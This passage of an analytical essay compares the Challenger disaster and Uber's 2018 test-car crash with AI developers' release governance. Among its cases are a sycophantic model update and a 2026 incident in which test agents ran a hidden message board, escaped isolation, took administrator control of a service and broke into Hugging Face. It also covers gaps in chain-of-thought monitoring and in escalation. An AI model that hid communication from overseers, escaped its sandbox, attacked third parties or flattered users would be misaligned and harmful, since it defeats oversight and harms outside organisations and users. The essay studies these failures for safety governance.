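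A few reckless managers probably don't explain the Challenger accident, because NASA lost Columbia seventeen years later despite having new managers and a new safety office. The new managers could have been reckless too, but they would be unlikely to make the same mistake about a different part by chance. The pressure had also continued. NASA (2006), in a volume on its own history, notes that during the 1990s senior managers replaced systems engineering, the method that had guided the Apollo program, with a "faster, better, cheaper" approach. After Columbia, NASA tried another reform, an independent technical authority.

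### What a clean record proves

A simple calculation shows how much 24 safe flights should have reassured anyone. Suppose each launch has the same probability p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n safe launches in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how large p could be before this chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, a result known as the rule of three.

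Under the rule, 24 safe flights are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 12%, or one in eight. The four test flights NASA had flown when it declared the shuttle operational were consistent with a rate of more than 50%. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Supporting the managers' figure this way would take 300,000 flights without a loss. If the engineers were right, 24 flights would still all succeed about 79% of the time, so both groups should have expected a clean record. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

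The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and engineers can have other reasons to think a system is safe or unsafe. Feynman pointed out that if the risk of disaster is substantial, flights will show troubles and near failures well before one is lost. O-rings had been damaged on earlier shuttle flights, but NASA's managers drew reassurance from each safe landing and paid too little attention to the damage.

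### Whether this applies to AI models

The rule of three assumes that every trial is alike. Shuttle flights were roughly alike until Challenger launched in much colder weather than any earlier flight. AI models differ from one another because each new one can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Even if its models had been identical, a developer with 20 uneventful releases could rule out only failure rates above about 15%.

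A record of safe releases can be misleading when each new model is more capable than the last. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1% for a developer's first model and doubles with each later one. There is about a 94% chance that the first six releases will all go well, but the seventh then carries a 6.4% risk, more than the first six combined. The doubling is hypothetical and may be far too pessimistic, since safeguards improve as well, but the developer can't tell from its clean record whether it is.

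A developer could count requests instead of releases, and a model that has handled billions of requests safely has an excellent record on common kinds of harm. That record is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because the number of future requests is also huge. By the rule of three, a year without a disaster is consistent with an average of up to three disasters a year under the same conditions. Requests also differ in how much they test the safeguards. For biological weapons, the relevant count is how many capable people have seriously tried to build one with the model's help, and that number could be zero.

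Barkett and colleagues argue that Vaughan's mechanism already operates in AI companies. They list four parts: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Each of their three case studies most clearly illustrates a different part, but they argue that AI developers show all four at once.

The paper's point about oversight is strong, since AI developers mostly judge themselves. There is weaker evidence for its claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted just as it did at NASA. Three of the four works it cites for this claim date from 2018 or earlier and deal with AI races in general, not with decisions to release particular models. There is also no public equivalent of Lund's testimony. Barkett and colleagues admit that this lack of evidence is a basic problem, because the full record of such a drift usually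 appears only after a disaster. They also concede that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA did at a similar stage, and that a worrying anomaly in a model is harder to recognize than a burnt O-ring.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI has a reasoned case for releasing models one after another, which it calls iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a 2025 post in which the company says it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence. Developers could only practise for such a jump, and would treat weak systems with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". Millions of users will find faults that no tester thought of, and a fault does less harm in a weak model than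 in a strong one. A company that kept its models secret until they were very powerful would have to find all those faults at once.

OpenAI's example of the older, more cautious approach was GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting this history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, which looks much like iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage also thought OpenAI's post tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. Zvi warned against concluding that the GPT-2 decision was silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. Anyone who calls a precaution unnecessary because nothing bad happened is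 making the same inference that NASA made from its safe landings.

David Robinson made a more fundamental objection in an October 2026 essay on leaving OpenAI, arguing that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures. His argument has some merit, since a company that relies on finding faults in use must expect some of them to do harm first. Whether that is a good reason to reject the approach depends on how bad the failures are. Much of engineering has improved through small failures, so the defence of iterative deployment depends on the first serious failure being small enough to learn from. A clean record doesn't show that it will be. Gradual release also doesn't limit what a model can do before its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 escaped during testing.

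The Challenger disaster isn't an argument against gradual release in itself, because the early flights did reveal the fault four years before it killed anyone. But nothing required NASA to stop once it had seen the damage. In the version of staged release that Barkett and colleagues propose, a developer would move to the next stage only with positive evidence that it was safe, and someone other than the people who want to ship would have the power to halt the release. If the release instead continued unless someone proved a problem, the stages would mainly make the company more confident.

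### Telling learning from normalization

A company that relaxes a safety rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary, or it may have got used to breaking it. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking which events its policy changes follow. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitive events, the policy's language should become more permissive, and exceptions based on rivals' behaviour should become entrenched.

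By this test, the public record is mixed. Competition was at least part of the reason for OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals and Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. But OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after a security incident, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own tests gave bad results.

NASA would have done fairly well on this test, though, which is a reason to distrust the test. The agency had data nearly every time it relaxed a limit. For example, it raised the amount of erosion it thought an O-ring could survive from 0.095 to 0.125 inches in response to a new experiment. But the engineers couldn't explain why damage varied so much from flight to flight, and Feynman thought that without an explanation, no number of safe flights could show that the next would be safe.

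Another sign is how an organization responds when its own prediction fails. NASA had calculated that O-ring erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and then one ring eroded by 0.171 inches. An organization that was learning would have stopped launching until it knew why its calculation was wrong. An AI developer could make its response easier to check by publishing, before it tests a model, which results would stop the release. But NASA's 1985 launch constraint was similar, and the manager who imposed it could waive it on his own.

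## Who can stop a launch inside an AI developer

The chief executive of an AI developer often has more power over a launch than the NASA manager who could waive a launch constraint he had set himself, because the chief executive also controls the safety teams' budget and chooses who advises on the launch. Employees can object, and at OpenAI and Anthropic a board committee or a trust can intervene from above. These checks are much more effective if a launch needs someone's agreement than if it goes ahead unless someone objects.

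### From test results to a release

OpenAI set out its procedure in an appendix to the 2025 Preparedness Framework. Staff test each covered model and write a report on its capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, they write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, which can ask for more tests or recommend for or against release. The decision is then made by "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate.

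The advisory group depends on the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks the chair and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group also promises to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its members must weigh disruption to a launch as well as danger. Leadership pays for the safeguards and makes the final decision on changes to the framework. One person can therefore set the threshold, fund the work it requires, judge whether that work is good enough and accept the remaining risk.

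Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, and they can report suspected violations. OpenAI kept this procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI must publish any material changes to the newer framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Its planned rewrite of the older framework may change the procedure.

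At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision on safeguards to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024, the company had appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the second post, so neither decision-maker was independent of the work. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the reports but did not have to approve a release. The 2026 rewrite requires their approval in one situation, when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk.

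In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind named three councils, two of its own and one at Google, that might approve its plan for a model with dangerous capabilities. Company staff run all three, and the framework doesn't say which council prevails if they disagree. Google DeepMind is part of Google, with no trust or nonprofit above it, so Google's management can overrule the councils.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
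|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Advising on the results | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| Deciding | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Internal councils |
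| Overruling | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Board; its approval and the trust's are compulsory in marginal-risk cases | Google's management |
| Changing the thresholds | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the trust | Google DeepMind |
| Paying for safeguards | Chief executive or a designee | Management | Management |

### The sycophancy update

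A launch that went wrong in April 2025 shows how such a procedure works when the evidence is mixed. On April 24, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

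Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and a trial of the update with a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the new version. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

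Several of the checks were less independent than they looked because they depended on whether users liked the answers. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI found that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial then measured whether users liked the resulting model, and the people who approved the launch relied on that result. A model trained to flatter will tend to do well in such a trial, so the trial could not have exposed the fault and probably helped to hide it.

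The automated tests missed the sycophancy because nobody had added a test for it to the launch process, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. That left the expert testers as the only check that didn't depend on user approval, and they had no power to block the launch. In OpenAI's defence, a few people's vague unease is weak evidence, and a company that stopped every launch over such unease would release very little.

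The formal procedure offered little help, because the framework requires a full review of an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published nine days before the rollout, had also moved persuasion, probably the closest category to this kind of harm, out of the framework and into OpenAI's general rules for model behaviour and use. The post-mortem does not name the people who decided to launch.

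After the sycophancy update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the trials look good. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it acted on concerns its researchers had raised during testing. This is good evidence that staff can stop a launch at OpenAI. But it was an easier case than the sycophancy update, because Astra had done badly on alignment tests and OpenAI had something else to sell. The next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price. It still isn't clear what OpenAI would do if its testers were uneasy but the test results looked good and it had no substitute ready.

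### Moving safety staff into research

In July 2026, two months before OpenAI held back that model, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. OpenAI had also dissolved three other safety-related teams since May 2024, including the Superalignment team.

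In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. The next day, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

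The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but differ over whether those people still form a team. The change may be smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests, because OpenAI had already told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

Chen argued for the July reorganization by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The sycophancy update supports this view. Developers introduced the fault during training, when they added the new reward, but the testers saw the model only at the end. A safety specialist involved in the decision to add the reward might have objected before there was a finished product to delay.

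Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Its members' priorities, and probably their promotions, depend on a manager who also has to deliver models. Dividing the work by subject also makes it harder to see weaknesses that affect every subject, such as a shortage of testers. The Safety Advisory Group could spot these weaknesses because it receives reports on every subject, but it mostly sees what the teams choose to write down. In 2025, a former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

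The argument for integration is much stronger for people who build safeguards, because they need to know early what the model's designers are planning, than for people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could embed the builders in research and give the judges a separate manager and budget, but in July it moved both under the same research leaders. Still, the new structure did not prevent a safety manager from delivering bad news, since Jain announced the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the move.

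### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, three days after that announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. It did not name them, but the *Wall Street Journal* identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The violations included work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The *Journal* reported that the researchers had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organization, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3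 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. They argue that if people can now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They fear that former colleagues will stop raising concerns and consulting outside experts.

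Korbak had been the technical contact when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests. If people in such jobs share less with outside evaluators, the evaluators will know less about the models they assess.

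The dismissals don't show that OpenAI punishes criticism. All three had criticized the industry in public for weeks, and in September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. A developer also has to protect its secrets, since protection against disloyal insiders is itself a safeguard. Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate. Both accounts could be true if researchers had routinely shared information with evaluators in ways that the written procedures forbade. In that case, OpenAI would have tolerated breaches of its own rules and then suddenly enforced them, and its remaining staff would need to know exactly what they may share.

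### The board committee and the trust

The dismissed researchers addressed their letter partly to the Safety and Security Committee, the body above OpenAI's management with the clearest duty to listen. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in 2024. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

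The committee has gained power since then. The 2025 framework lets it review decisions and demand information, while the full board can reverse a decision. Under agreements that OpenAI reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release itself, even if the company's thresholds would allow it. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra. Taken together, these accounts most likely mean that a launch approved by management goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

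The public does not know how often the committee has stepped in. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may well have obtained changes in private, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it ever uses its veto.

Its members also have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the board of the for-profit company. These nine have to put the nonprofit's mission first, while the company's investors expect returns. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined the board and the committee in September 2026. That month, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026)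 that OpenAI, like the rest of the industry, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a reason not to be reassured by his own appointment.

Christiano had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. Their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. Their appointments include Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, neither of whom is a specialist in AI safety. The trustees now also have a say over outside reviews, but they have no general veto over releases.

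Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the powers of its trust without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, which is reasonable because trustees can make mistakes. But it also makes the trust least secure when a decision would cost shareholders the most money.

Neither body is publicly known to have blocked a launch against management's wishes. Management may never have insisted on a bad launch, or directors who meet occasionally and rely on management's reports may rarely know enough to object. David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, gave some support to the second explanation in his essay on leaving the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that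 he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Directors who read such reports would be relying on the work of people who felt rushed.

### The case for one person in charge

A chief executive who controls every layer can stop all the work at once, as OpenAI's management did when it ordered its halt in August 2026, while a committee would first have to schedule a meeting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built an off switch into their own program, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

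Deciding to stop an AI system can take longer than stopping it. On September 20, an agent in training used a gap in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The published account doesn't explain the delay, but OpenAI probably spent part of that time deciding what to do. The decision would presumably have taken longer if several bodies had needed to agree.

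Putting one person in charge also makes it clear who is responsible. At Macondo, BP's divided chains of command left even a senior engineer unsure who was. An AI developer with an advisory group, a scaling officer, a board committee and a trust could have the same problem, with each assuming that another has looked closely at the launch. And a chief executive usually knows more about the product than a part-time director does.

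These are good arguments for letting one person stop a launch, but weak ones for letting one person start it. A developer could let the chief executive, the head of safety or the board committee order a halt alone, and require both management and the committee to approve a major release. This would delay some safe launches, which can also reduce safety, for instance if defenders could have used the model to find flaws in their own software. But the four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release would have given a committee time to read the reports and ask questions.

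A second approval probably would not have stopped the sycophancy update, even if OpenAI had required one for such a small release. The committee would have seen the same good test and trial results, and would have learned about the testers' unease only if somebody had thought it worth passing on.

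## Two AI accidents and the organizations behind them

Developers also take risks before a launch, when they test unfinished systems, and they rarely need outside approval for these tests. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies ran their tests without several safeguards they could have used, often for reasons that made sense individually, and relied heavily on the few that remained.

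### Uber's test car in Tempe

The Uber crash is the better documented publicly of the two accidents because a government agency investigated the company as well as the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency. Congress requires it to find the probable causes of transport accidents and recommend improvements, and it doesn't assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

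The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 45 mph on a lit road when a 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.

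The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Uber employed an operator to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

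Uber had weakened or left out at least five protections that might have made up for one person's inattention.

| Safeguard | What Uber had done | Its reason | What it did after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking | Switched them off whenever its own system was driving | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands | Changed its own radars' frequency and agreed priorities with Volvo, so that both systems could run |
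| Emergency braking by Uber's own system | Delayed it for a second, and didn't use it just to make an unavoidable crash less severe | False alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason | Removed the delay and allowed braking to reduce the force of a crash |
| A second operator in the car | Dropped this person about five months before the crash | It could run more cars, and a new tablet had made it easier to record the system's mistakes | Brought the second operator back |
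| Supervision of operators | Installed cameras facing them but rarely watched the recordings | None on record | Installed cameras that detect inattention and alert both operator and supervisor |
| Safety management | Had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan | None on record | Set up a safety department separate from development and testing |

Volvo's own emergency braking system would probably have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

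Uber had a real reason for switching that system off, but it solved the radar problem within nine months once it had an incentive to. The delay in braking is harder to judge. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and false alarms could still be a problem at 45 mph.

### How the NTSB traced the gaps to one safety culture

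The gaps made one another worse. Uber limited what the car would do in an emergency, which made the operator more important. It then cut the number of people in the car from two to one, gave the remaining person an extra task and seldom checked whether she was watching the road. The NTSB pointed out that the effect of losing one safeguard depends on what the others can do. At Uber, the head of operations was responsible for assessing this. That person was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

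The operator's lapse was also predictable. Research the NTSB cited shows that people are very bad at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought the company had grown complacent in the same way. He wrote in a concurring statement that Uber had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well". Its earlier accidents would have encouraged this complacency, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. NASA's managers had drawn similar reassurance from the shuttle's safe landings.

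Uber had evidence that its rules weren't working. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing recordings found 18 operators breaking the phone ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, but it still usually checked recordings only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's recordings. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

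Knowledge about pedestrians had not reached Uber's engineers either. The company used motorized dummies to train its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Yet the driving software did not account for pedestrians who intended to cross there.

The NTSB checked Uber for the four parts of a safety management system (policies, risk management, continual checking, and training and communication) and found gaps in all of them. Uber's policy called for drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but the company never tested this operator, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".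 It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

It is unclear how much "culture" explains here, because most of the evidence for Uber's bad culture consists of the same gaps that the culture is supposed to have caused, and the NTSB didn't compare Uber with developers whose test cars had killed nobody. The decisions also had different motives. The radar problem was technical, while dropping the second operator let Uber test more cars. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that Uber had no dedicated, experienced person to assess the combined effect of these decisions. BP had a similar gap with the cement at Macondo.

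Uber's response to the crash supports the idea of a shared origin, because one decision by management improved every layer. The company stopped testing on public roads everywhere, ordered an internal and an external review, and then repaired the braking, staffing, supervision and policies together. Employees could now also ask for testing to stop if they had a safety concern.

No outsider was in a position to notice the problem earlier. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test, and its rules set no specific safety requirements for cars with a person inside. The state suspended Uber's testing after the crash but did not change its rules, so in November 2019 another company could still test there just as Uber had.

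### OpenAI's test without filters

Like Uber, OpenAI was testing an unfinished system and expected the test to be contained. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a very persistent research model that it never meant to release.

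OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing this kind of work. When it first disclosed the incident on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled". Removing them made sense, because the test would otherwise have partly measured the filters. The company relied instead on isolation, with each AI agent working in its own closed environment. The agents had no direct access to the internet and, in this test, no permission to communicate with each other.

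But OpenAI also went without protections that the test did not obviously require it to remove. One was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding by AI agents, but not these evaluations. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't make the model less capable, so the aim of measuring its full ability can't justify leaving out the monitoring. OpenAI explained that it had historically concentrated its monitoring on internal coding.

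The versions customers use also come with instructions to stay within bounds, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its usual set-up for customers could reduce a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. These protections might have affected the test scores, so leaving them out is easier to defend than leaving out the monitoring.

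The choice of tasks added to the danger. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI gave these tasks to models it had trained to keep trying. It later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from this unsolved group.

### Eight weeks of warnings

In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, which became a sort of message board. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using it and also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. The agents continued this behavior. OpenAI hasn't published what the team did with these observations, but it has admitted to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs.

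On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff investigated and linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give their reasons. It also isn't clear whether they knew about the message board at the time or OpenAI worked that out later.

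The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness and built a new version. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a security fault. But the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board, which a team elsewhere in the company had seen more than five weeks earlier, or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the incident as a software repair, but they also needed to ask why the models were behaving this way.

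OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. The repair had incidentally erased the message board, but agents set up another the next day and again reached the internet. From July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board that week and about 700 joined the attack.

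Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself before OpenAI noticed it, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and on July 20 they connected the agents' activity to the attack.

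The delay may have affected the models as well as the investigation. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was available. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had become more common over one of the training runs behind this model, and that training had reinforced such behaviour. If the team that saw the board in late May had been able to stop the training, the model in the July tests might have been less prone to this behaviour. The failure to act on one warning could therefore have weakened both the agents' isolation and their alignment.

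### What OpenAI concluded and changed

OpenAI published two slightly different accounts on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post summarizing that report, it wrote that they "should have". In the post, it also named weaknesses in escalation as a contributing cause, which is a more direct admission that the organization failed as well as the technology.

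OpenAI's main security lesson resembles the argument for defense in depth. It concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that prevention, detection and response each need several overlapping, independent controls. It mainly meant technical independence, so that breaking one network barrier doesn't open the next. But the staff on call on June 27 had to decide whether to stop the run based on what they knew and what they thought they were supposed to do, and a second network barrier would not have helped them decide.

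OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, and severe alerts page staff at any hour. It is defining which behaviour people must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run or approve restarting it. The tests restarted on July 7 although the people who had dealt with the incident were missing an important fact. A rule on who approves a restart helps only if that person also hears from the teams that have been monitoring the models.

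The most important change may be to the burden of proof. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Before Challenger's launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers were likewise expected to show that launching was unsafe.

OpenAI announced this rule less than a month before the alert of September 20, yet it let an agent's training job run for another two and a half hours after that alert. The company may not have classed the alert as one of the most severe. Even so, a written rule doesn't make it easy for someone on call to stop an expensive training run.

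OpenAI also plans to centralize its response to incidents. This should help with the problem in July, when different people had different pieces of the information. It could also create a new common cause of failure, since one team that misreads a kind of behaviour will misread it everywhere. Uber instead placed its safety department in a separate part of the company from the people developing and testing the cars.

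### Who investigated what

The evidence about the two organizations is very unequal.

| | The Uber crash | Hugging Face, by OpenAI | Hugging Face, by METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | A federal agency with a legal mandate | The company itself, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Two people from METR and one from Redwood, an AI safety organization |
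| Time from accident to report | 20 months | About six weeks | About six weeks, with six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Examination of the organization | Staffing, supervision, training, policies and management | A short account of missed signals, while a separate review continued | None |
| Control over what became public | The NTSB | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

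NTSB investigators interviewed operators and the supervisor of the woman who was driving, examined disciplinary records and asked how often managers had watched the recordings. Uber took part in the investigation and supplied much of the data, but did not decide which questions the NTSB asked. This is why the public knows whether anyone ever checked this operator's recordings, but not why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on June 27.

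OpenAI published its account quickly, and it is detailed and in places embarrassing to the company. CrowdStrike, an outside firm, checked important findings, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and the technical report concentrates on technical lessons. It lists minute by minute what many agents did in the eight weeks before the detection and includes only a few sentences on what people decided.

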